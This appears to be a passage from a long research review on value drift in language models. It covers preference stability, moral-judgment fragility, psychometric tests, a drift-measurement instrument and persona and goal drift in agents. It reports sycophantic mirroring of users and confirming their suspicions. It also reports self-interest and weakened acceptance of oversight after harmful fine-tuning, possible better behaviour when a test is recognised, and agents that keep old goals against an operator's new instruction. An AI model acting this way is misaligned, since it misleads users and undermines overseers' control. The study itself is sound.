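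A fixed model can follow its users' values to some extent, because users bring those values into the context. Huang and colleagues found that when a user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value in about 20% of cases where it responded supportively and 1.2% of cases where it strongly resisted the user. A parent who says that children should decide about their own photographs will therefore probably get a different answer from one who says nothing. This mirroring works less well for norms so ordinary that nobody thinks to mention them. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or flattery.

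It isn't always good for a model to keep up with its users. If a population gradually came to support the persecution of a minority, a fixed model that still condemned persecution would conflict with its users more each year. F would rise, but few people outside that population would want the provider to correct this. A fixed model could also preserve a prejudice its users have outgrown. A high F shows that the model and its users have moved apart, but someone still has to judge which of them is right.

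This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a model's values lie entirely in its fit with its users. They need a standard for good fit other than agreement. The most natural candidates, such as what people would endorse after reflection or what a fair political process would decide, are much harder to measure than agreement. Direct evidence is also scarce. A straightforward study would freeze a set of questions and a model's answers, and have a new representative panel judge the answers every year.

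### When the model helps to change its users

The parents in the example might have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to AI. But a model that talks to many people can also influence the standards they judge it by. An undated forum post, *AI models inherently alter “human values”*, argues that this is unavoidable even for a perfectly aligned model.

The post describes Gail, who has a casual interest in archery and ukulele covers of game music. An ideal video recommender learns exactly what Gail likes and recommends only that. Three months later, Gail has joined an archery club and is tired of the ukulele. If the recommender keeps to the original interests, its suggestions no longer suit Gail, but if it updates, it serves interests it helped to create. Neither policy leaves Gail's preferences as they would have been without the recommender, so "do what the user wants" doesn't determine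 which policy is aligned.

The argument is persuasive, but it also applies to friends, teachers and books. The post accepts this and argues that AI differs because it gains authority from the institutions that use it and from its association with science. It also maintains that an aligned model reshapes values as much as a misaligned one. It gives good reasons to think that both have some influence, but much weaker ones to think that they have equal influence. A chatbot that asks what matters to you probably changes your values less, and in a way you would mind less, than one that tells you what to think.

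Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a false belief with the AI's help, and in 0.018% that a user had acted on its guidance and regretted it. In one pattern, users sent messages Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly taken on values that weren't their own, but their method could hardly have found many, because the user would have had to notice the change and mention it in the same conversation.

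The process often escalated within a conversation. A user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built a larger suspicion on it. A model with fixed weights and no memory keeps nothing once the chat ends, but the user may open the next chat with stronger beliefs and so give the model a different context from the start. The user then carries the effects of one chat into the next, as a file of notes does for an assistant with memory.

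Users' approval could amplify such changes. Conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. If people return more often for the conversations they like, a fixed model's behaviour will influence its own usage mix, and the two parts of the earlier formula will no longer have independent causes. In months when mental health made up a larger share of rated conversations, the rate of disempowerment potential within that topic also tended to be higher (correlation 0.92). The model's responses may have attracted users, but Sharma and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in who gave ratings.

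The loop affects a model's weights only when a developer trains the next model on such approval. Sharma and colleagues tested this step with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by what people are likely to prefer. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. This strong selection did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training with this preference model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have corrected it either.

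Users' approval is therefore a poor measure of fit, at least at the time they give it. Regret seems more informative because it shows that users themselves think something went wrong, but most of those who adopted false beliefs said they still held them and expressed no regret. The more completely a model changes someone's standards, the less likely that person is to object, so a provider would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as what users believed beforehand or what they think months after they stop using the product.

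### Drift in people or drift in the model?

The obvious objection is that the change is entirely in the users. A father stops being taller than his daughter when she outgrows him, even though his own height stays the same. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, in which a new description becomes true of something because something else has changed. By this argument, a fixed model that now offends its users has undergone only a Cambridge change, and "value drift" is the wrong name for it.

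Defenders of the view can reply that alignment is a relation between a model and its users, so a change in either can break it. If a provider promised that its model would act in accordance with its users' values, leaving the weights unchanged isn't enough to keep that promise.

The reply succeeds for alignment, but it doesn't show that the model's values have changed, because the model that approves of the photographs treats the same things as good in both years. Calling this value drift requires counting the users as part of the system. That is hard to justify when the users' opinions changed for reasons unrelated to the model. It is more reasonable when conversations with the model changed their opinions, because the model's answers and the users' beliefs are then parts of one process, and neither can explain the result alone.

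The term "value drift" fits a change in the usage mix less well. In the example with false beliefs, the rate rose from 3% to 5% although neither the model's answers nor anyone's idea of a good answer changed. A doctor who moves from a skin clinic to a cancer ward delivers more bad news, but her bedside manner may stay the same. The provider still has good reason to act, since two more chats in every hundred now go wrong. It could improve the model's answers to personal questions or send people in a crisis to someone better able to help.

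## Is there a stable set of values to drift from?

All four views compare an earlier state with a later one: a model before and after an update, a character at turn 1 and turn 100, an assistant before and after six months of notes, or a model and its users in two different years. Such a comparison means little if the model had no settled values to begin with, or if running the same test twice on an unchanged model would have produced an equally large difference.

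### Choices that fit a single scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the main case that models have stable values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a tendency to pick option A would cancel out.

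They then tried to fit all of a model's choices to one scale, on which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and an amount of noise σ(x). The model picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and each has noise of 0.7, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

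A model whose preferences fit such a scale usually won't prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed such a cycle. The scale also fitted larger models' preferences better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. Scales fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of their other choices on average. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so a stable ranking of outcomes may be a poor guide to what a model will do.

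### Ladders and cycles

If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They turned each into seven versions, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the least desirable version is a treatment that eases symptoms, and the most desirable is one that cures the disease. The researchers compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether improving an outcome ever made the model less likely to choose it.

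Across 16 model configurations, this held in 59.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 model with only pre-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps directly, they chose the higher one 97% of the time, so they could tell which version was better. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent, by 17 to 33 percentage points, but made GLM-4.5 less coherent.

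The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. A looser test found a reliable upward trend in 77% of cases. The models therefore tend to prefer better outcomes, but their choices are only loosely consistent. They were most coherent about life and species and least coherent about personal freedom and religion, so a model may have a clear starting point on one subject and hardly any on another.

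*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model can behave as if it had several consistent rankings and used a different one each time. For example, a model might use three rankings, each a third of the time, listed here from most to least preferred: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It would then prefer A to B in two thirds of its answers, B to C in two thirds, and C to A in two thirds. These preferences form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent.

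Researchers tested seven models with up to 35 billion parameters on every pair from lists of 50 items. In one task, the model had to choose which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the wording and order the same. On this task, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with about 2.6 for human answers.

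This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less than it appears to. They found the fewest cycles in their largest models, and their list of outcomes was much more varied. Chawla and colleagues' main statistical test also requires more than an absence of cycles. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it has to pick x over z at least 80% of the time to pass. A model that values outcomes on a single scale can fail this test if some outcomes are noisier than others, but it can't produce the cycle with the athlete.

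If a model ranks its values in several ways, two users can see different priorities on the same day, and a tester who asks each question once could mistake this for drift. Context might also change how often each ranking appears. Suppose a model puts honesty above kindness in 70% of new chats but in only 30% of long ones. Its usual priority has reversed, even though both rankings already appeared in new chats.

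### Moral verdicts that flip

How someone tells a story shouldn't usually change who was at fault in it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged who was to blame. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. The researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict.

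| Change | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | The weather or the time of day is different. | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | The narrator adds that friends took their side. | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The story is in the third person. | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | The model explains before it gives a verdict. | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | The same instructions move to the system prompt. | 22.5% |
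| No instructions | The model gets only the story and replies freely. | 55.0% |

When the researchers asked the models about the same unaltered post three times, at least one verdict differed in 4% to 13% of cases. Chance could therefore explain most flips after surface edits, but not those after a change in point of view. The 55% figure partly reflects how hard the replies were to label. Another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and two people who did the same job agreed only 66% of the time.

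Most flips happened in unclear cases. When a model had originally blamed nobody, 54% of its verdicts changed after a rewrite, compared with 9% when it had blamed the other person. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models blamed him. A person might also read that sentence as arrogant, so not every flip is an error.

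The effect of the format is harder to excuse. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they used verdict labels, but in only 9% when they replied freely. A company that replaced a form with a plain chat box could therefore find its model suddenly much more lenient. Models that reasoned at length also changed their verdicts in 19% of cases when the format changed.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests how models answer moral questions when irrelevant material comes first. The researchers used 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They measured changes in the probability of each answer rather than how often the model switched answers, so a drop from 95% to 65% counts as a 30-point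 shift even if the model still favors the same answer.

In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama-3.2-3B was almost 30 points less likely to choose the moral action after unpleasant texts than with no added text. But compared with neutral texts, the largest drop in any model was about 9 points, so most of Llama's shift seems to come from adding any text at all. The mood of the text mattered more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. After unpleasant texts, Gemma-3-4B was 48 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong than with no added text, and 53 points more likely than after neutral texts. Both are small models, and GPT-4.1 shifted less, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models.

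### Questionnaires before and after a conversation

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of stability in people's values. Ipsative stability means that a person's priorities stay in the same order, such as tradition above power. Rank-order stability means that people keep their places relative to each other, so whoever scored highest on benevolence still does. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) measured both in 21 models. They gave each model a 40-item questionnaire about ten values after short conversations on grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, none of which should affect anyone's values.

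Without an assigned persona, the most stable model, a version of Mixtral, ranked values in much the same order across topics, with a correlation of 0.84, and was no less stable after longer conversations. The correlation was only 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without chat training. When Mixtral played characters from Tolkien's books, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. For comparison, rank-order stability was 0.66 in a study that followed people from age 20 to 28.

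Mixtral's characters kept fairly steady priorities by the ipsative measure, but they became more alike, which a tester who followed only one character could miss and report as stability. Even in the steadiest models, the characters' values correlated only weakly (below 0.3) with how much money they gave a beggar in a story.

Kovač and colleagues asked each item separately, so one answer couldn't affect the next. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead gave seven models a 120-item personality test and kept earlier questions and answers in the context, as in an ordinary chat. This history usually made answers more consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three versions for 91% of questions with history and 45% without it. But history also shifted the personality scores, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

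To find out why, Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer with the neutral option, which models normally chose two or three times in the whole test. The two GPT models then chose it about 30 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. A model's answers can therefore agree because it is copying the earlier answers in its context, so consistency within a session is weak evidence of a stable trait. These are older models, and the test measured traits such as extraversion rather than values.

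In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk tests to 56 models and concluded that the resulting profiles mostly reflect biases in how models respond. Suppose a model tends to agree with any statement. If every item on a scale describes a generous person, the model will look reliably generous, but if half the items describe a selfish one, its answers will contradict each other. Meyer and colleagues could predict how reliable a test appeared almost entirely from the share of items on which the trait and the bias pointed in opposite directions.

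*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) seems to support the view that models have stable values, since it found that answers to repeated tests contain stable information about which model gave them. Both results can be true, because a stable bias would also distinguish one model from another. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, but cautions that stable responses don't necessarily indicate stable internal states.

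A model's self-ratings can also stay stable while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with assigned personas rated themselves almost the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, but observers' ratings of the most strongly marked personas fell by about 3 to 4 points over the same turns.

### How much two identical tests can differ

For most questions, a model's starting point is therefore the rate at which it gives a certain answer to a certain kind of question in a stated format. Testers can only estimate this rate from a sample, and the estimate varies between samples even if the rate stays the same.

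Suppose a model gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and a tester asks it 200 questions. The expected number of bad answers is 20, with a variance of 200 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 18. If the tester runs the test again, the difference between the two runs has a variance of 18 + 18 = 36, so its standard deviation is 6 answers, or 3 percentage points. The runs will differ by at least 3 points about 36% of the time, and by at least 5 points about 11% of the time. Results of 8% on Monday and 13% on Tuesday would therefore not be very surprising from an unchanged model.

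The calculation assumes that every question carries the same risk. If 20 of the questions always got a bad answer and the other 180 never did, repeated runs would match exactly. Real tests usually fall between these two cases, so testers need to measure how much the results vary from run to run.

### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan designed his test around this problem. He changed the models' weights by training them on harmful advice, so his results are about how to measure drift and don't show that a model drifts while its weights stay fixed.

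Kaplan's test starts from questions he calls stems, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Each stem has six paraphrases. One set of 30 stems tests self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs. Another 30 test whether it accepts oversight. A third set contains 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate model labels each answer as aligned or not. Paraphrases of a question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan counts the 180 self-interest questions as 30 independent ones to avoid overstating the test's precision.

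In the null test, each model version answered every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same weights and settings, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Few earlier studies included such a check, although a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions reported how often one version's answers differed between runs. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better judge.

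Kaplan then checked whether the instrument could detect changes of known size. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the harmful share, or dose, from 0% to 100%. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice, because any extra training can change a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

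The minimum detectable drift is the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time, or 2.8 standard errors. It was about 3 points for self-interest in Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 11 points for self-interest and oversight in the noisier configurations, and as much as 23 points for harmful requests. In the example with 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, so the minimum detectable drift is 8.4 points. To detect a change of 2 points, the tester would need (8.4/2)² ≈ 18 times as many questions, or about 3,500 per run.

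An overall score can barely change even when individual values change a lot. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions, fully harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. Kaplan picked out these two dimensions after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an effect, so he wrote new questions for the main study. Self-interest still worsened in that study, by 12 points.

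Reasoning hid even more of the shift, as it had with harmful medical advice. At the three-quarters dose, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 30.4 points with reasoning off but by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little to detect. The model's activations had also moved most of the way towards those of the copy trained only on harmful answers. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the shift from 21 points to 5.

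Kaplan checked whether the model was planning to misbehave and then covering it up. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so this was not the main explanation. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mostly changed how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also give the original safety training a chance to take effect. Even meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, seemed to hide some of the shift, though this result is less certain.

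### What a claim of drift needs

Before claiming that a model has drifted, a tester should repeat the earlier test under identical conditions to learn how much the results vary by chance. For drift within a conversation, that means running the test many times at both turn 1 and turn 100. The tester should ask each question in several wordings and keep the format and reasoning setting the same, unless one of those is the change under study.

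A report should also state the smallest change its test could detect for each value it covers. Otherwise, a finding of "no drift" may only mean that the test was too small. Any drift reported should be larger than the variation between repeated tests of the unchanged model.

The judge should also stay the same, because results can depend on who or what does the judging, as they did in the companion test ANCHOR. An imperfect judge is less of a problem than a changed one. On known examples, Kaplan's judge recognised 77% of harmful medical answers and never flagged a correct one. If the true rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 20%, the rate measured with such a judge would rise from 7.7% to 15.4%. This would understate the change but would not show a change where there was none. If the tester switched to a perfect judge between the two tests, an unchanged rate of 10% would seem to rise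 from 7.7% to 10%. The judge is often a commercial model itself, so testers should use a dated snapshot and keep the old answers for any new judge to rescore.

Testers also need to check whether the model recognises the test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a change in how often it does so could look like a change in its values. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests shifted no more or less than answers to the others. This is some reassurance about accidental drift, but it doesn't rule out a model deliberately hiding a change. Questions drawn unpredictably from real conversations would be harder to recognise as tests, but Kaplan had none to compare with his own.

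## Do long conversations change a model's values or only its manner?

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives careful advice at turn 1. By turn 100 it makes jokes, says debt is nothing to worry about, no longer recommends low-risk funds as its system prompt instructs, and helps the user hide income from the tax office. Its manner has changed, along with its stated belief about debt, its pursuit of an assigned goal, and its willingness to do harm. Any of these can change without the others, so a change of manner is weak evidence about values. Much of the research on long conversations measures manner.

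### Does the model stop attending to its instructions?

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long chatbots keep following simple instructions. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a different system prompt, such as to answer joyfully or in French. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's last message with a test question. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own instruction less and less as the rounds went on, and began to follow its partner's.

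The researchers suspected that a model pays less attention to its instructions as a conversation grows. When the model produces a token, each head in its attention layers gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head spread its weight evenly, a system prompt of 100 tokens would get 50% of the weight in a context of 200 tokens, but only 5% in a context of 2,000. The head would then pass on mostly information from the conversation.

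In the real attention head that Li and colleagues examined, π fell less smoothly. It stayed about level while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply after its partner added text. They explain this with a simplified model in which each token corresponds to a vector. The system prompt's vectors lie within a narrow cone. The vectors for the language model's own text stay close to that cone because the model builds them from weighted sums of existing vectors. The vectors for the partner's text can point in new directions, which widens the cone and leaves the system prompt with a smaller part of it.

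To counteract the decay, Li and colleagues replaced π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrank the other weights so that the total stayed at 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. In later rounds, repeating the system prompt during the conversation worked better than this method.

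This explanation has gaps. Li and colleagues showed the decay in one attention head of a 7-billion-parameter model but measured the drift in a 70-billion-parameter model, and they acknowledge showing only that the two occur together. Boosting attention to an instruction would probably make a model follow it better whatever had weakened it, so the remedy's success doesn't show that lost attention caused the drift. Declining attention to a system prompt also can't explain why models left the Assistant persona in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, because those models had no system prompt.

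### A return to the default

If instructions lose their influence, a model's default behaviour should return. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues observed this in seven models in *Persistent Personas?* (2025). They had each model play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds, and asked test questions at ten points. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style, more so when the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when the user interviewed the character. Their answers on a personality test became less like the character's and more like those of the same model with no character assigned. Larger models also changed, but less.

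The models also became safer. In character, they at first complied with harmful requests more often than the default Assistant, but their refusal rate rose towards the Assistant's as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially gave advice on how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, the models also began to refuse harmless requests more often, such as one about how to stage a massacre for a television show.

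Persona drift is therefore not always a decline. These results fit the fixed-weights view well, since the default comes from training and an instruction displaces it only temporarily. If a tutor meant to teach by asking questions went back to giving answers, the company using it would still have a problem, but the tutor would have lost a teaching method, not a value. The test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, so few users would get that far.

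### Real coding sessions

Coding agents usually have no persona other than the default Assistant. *ContextEcho* covers 57 long sessions, mostly programming work, that users donated for research. The researchers copied the context at various points, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so that no question could influence the rest of the session. When asked about its favourite programming language in a control context, one model answered that it had no preferences, but with a coding session in its context it chose Python.

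Researchers tested 23 models with one long session and with a control context of meaningless filler that had the same length and turn structure. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it resembled the Assistant's usual style. Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower with the real session than with the filler, and length alone can't explain this difference.

The change also was not gradual. Some models shifted almost at once and others after dozens of steps. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and then shrank slightly. Shuffled text from the session and text from an unrelated session both had a similar effect. The models seem to react early to being in the middle of coding work, even when that work comes from another session. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of 0.03 points over 169 cases.

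The size of the shift is uncertain. The main judge model's scores gave an average shift of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but scores from five judge models disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero. The scores agreed more on which models shifted most. In an extension from September 2026, one of the newest models, Claude Opus 5, shifted by 1.2 points, while another, GPT-6, hardly changed.

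None of this shows a change in values. A model that names a favourite language instead of disclaiming preferences has changed how it presents itself, and when the researchers asked the models what they were, the answers stayed close to the Assistant's. *ContextEcho* also defines persona drift only in terms of the observable style of the answers. The shift did cause practical problems, because with the session in context, Claude models more often added commentary when the user had asked for a single command and nothing else, which can break a program that tries to run the output.

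### Restating the instructions

In *ContextEcho*, a single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the measured models back to the top of the scale. This result should be discounted somewhat, because the reminder told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly states the expected answer about programming languages. On several other formatting tasks, a reminder that did not mention the persona worked just as well.

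*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares ways of reminding a model of its persona. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Judge models rated the student's symptoms every four turns. Repeating the whole description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The researchers found no evidence that sending reminders only after the ratings changed worked better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

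Telling the model which behaviours to correct reduced drift by 87%. But the program that wrote these corrections had access to the same ratings that measured the drift, so the corrections were partly tailored to the test. No method eliminated drift.

Even if a reminder gets the model to behave as it did at the start, something important may still have changed. A person who is honest only when reminded is less committed to honesty than one who needs no reminder.

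### Stated beliefs and actions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task and counted how often the answers changed. They also gave the models tasks in which an action implied a belief. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might have to choose between a vegan restaurant and a non-vegan one.

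In one set of experiments, two models discussed moral dilemmas and questionable requests for ten rounds. After a debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated answers and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%, but their actions changed about equally often, in 40.6% and 40.0% of cases. Judged only by stated answers, GPT-5 would have seemed more than twice as easy to influence. When one model tried to persuade the other, stated answers mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions changed more as the conversation continued.

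These figures probably overstate how easily a model changes its position on an ordinary moral question, because Geng and colleagues picked requests that one model accepted and another refused. Not every change was for the worse. Claude often refused these requests, which made it more likely to persuade the other model that they were harmful.

In another set of experiments, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, without anyone trying to persuade them, and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, generally in the direction of what they had read. Geng notes in an article for AIhub that more capable models often shifted further, perhaps because they absorb more of the context.

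Some of these answers might have changed by chance. When GPT-5 did its own online research instead of reading a long text, it changed only 1.7% of its stated answers. That figure would have been higher if its answers varied much between runs, so the 13.5% change after reading is probably a real effect. The evidence about its actions is weaker, because they changed in about 10% of cases whether it read the text or did research, and chance might account for much of that.

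A model that changes its answers after reading a good argument may simply have learned something. To test this, Geng and colleagues took three conservative works and hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each of ten political topics. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers, the same as with the full text. It seems to have picked up the works' general outlook without needing their arguments on the topic. But it also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so those passages were enough to shift it on their own.

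An assistant that adopts the outlook of a text it has just read is more likely to show value drift than one that starts to name a favourite programming language, especially if its actions change too. On the character view, however, the assistant may be speaking in the voice of the text's author. Geng and colleagues measured the change immediately after the task, so it could also fade once the conversation moves on.

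### Agents that abandon an assigned goal

Arike and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget invested in stocks that matched the assigned goal. An agent that put 80% of its budget into those stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

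With an ordinary system prompt, the agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when assigned the profit goal, so some almost abandoned it. They scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when assigned the emissions goal. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example with the argument that higher profits would help pension funds. An agent that gives in to such a message may be acting on values from its training, against a goal its operator has just assigned. If a model's values are in its weights, that agent would be keeping its values rather than drifting from them.

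In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more after longer temporary phases, and they were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy new ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, including some whose temporary phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

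To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all the drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the system prompt was probably not the main cause. This doesn't rule out attention decay, because Li and colleagues saw attention fall between turns, and the filler was only one turn. When Arike's team kept the turns but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The agents may therefore have been copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings also gets a high drift score, even though it hasn't adopted another goal.

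### Drift inherited from a weaker model

Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-market test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had newer models continue trading from a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, generally moved even further from the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

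Some of this came more from leaving old holdings in place than from adopting a new goal. When the newer models took over after a temporary phase of 32 steps, most put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. They still appeared to have drifted because the score counts the whole portfolio. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held.

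Asking an agent about its goal can help to distinguish an agent that has lost track of the goal from one that knows it but doesn't pursue it. In the study by Arike and colleagues, the models that drifted most also named the wrong goal most often at the end, apparently because they had lost track of what they were supposed to do. Many of the newer models knew what they were supposed to do and still didn't do it.

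A model's own history can also outweigh a new instruction. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, consistently kept pursuing profits. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal. A test that rewards consistency would have scored the agents that kept the old goal well, even though they were ignoring their operator.

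Whether goal drift is bad depends on the goal. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patient deaths and messages from the administration pushed the agents to treat the sickest first, and the researchers counted an agent that did so as having drifted. Most of the newer models resisted this pressure, but someone who wants a model to have good values might prefer the ones that gave in.

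### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift usually settles at a steady level, although many people expect it to keep growing as a conversation gets longer. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. They measured the difference using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_t, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

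The researchers tested three open-weight models in conversations of about eight to ten turns, in which the models rewrote text or played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. To estimate where it settled, they fitted the change from each turn to the next with a straight line:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b · D_t + noise.

If b is negative, the expected change in divergence is zero at D* = −a/b. For example, if a = 4 and b = −0.2, D* is 20. The next change is then −1 on average from a divergence of 25, and +1 from 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated D* was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

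The line does not prove that anything pulls the model back. If D_t varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and b would still be negative. The results show that the divergence didn't grow steadily over a few turns, which is useful but much weaker than a general law about long conversations.

The comparison could also miss drift that both models share. GPT-4.1 read the same history, so if a persuasive user moved both models towards the same view, D_t would not change. Dongre and colleagues set out to study the loss of relevant information, which they distinguish from a departure from intended values. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that a debate can change a model's stated beliefs.

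### Attractor states

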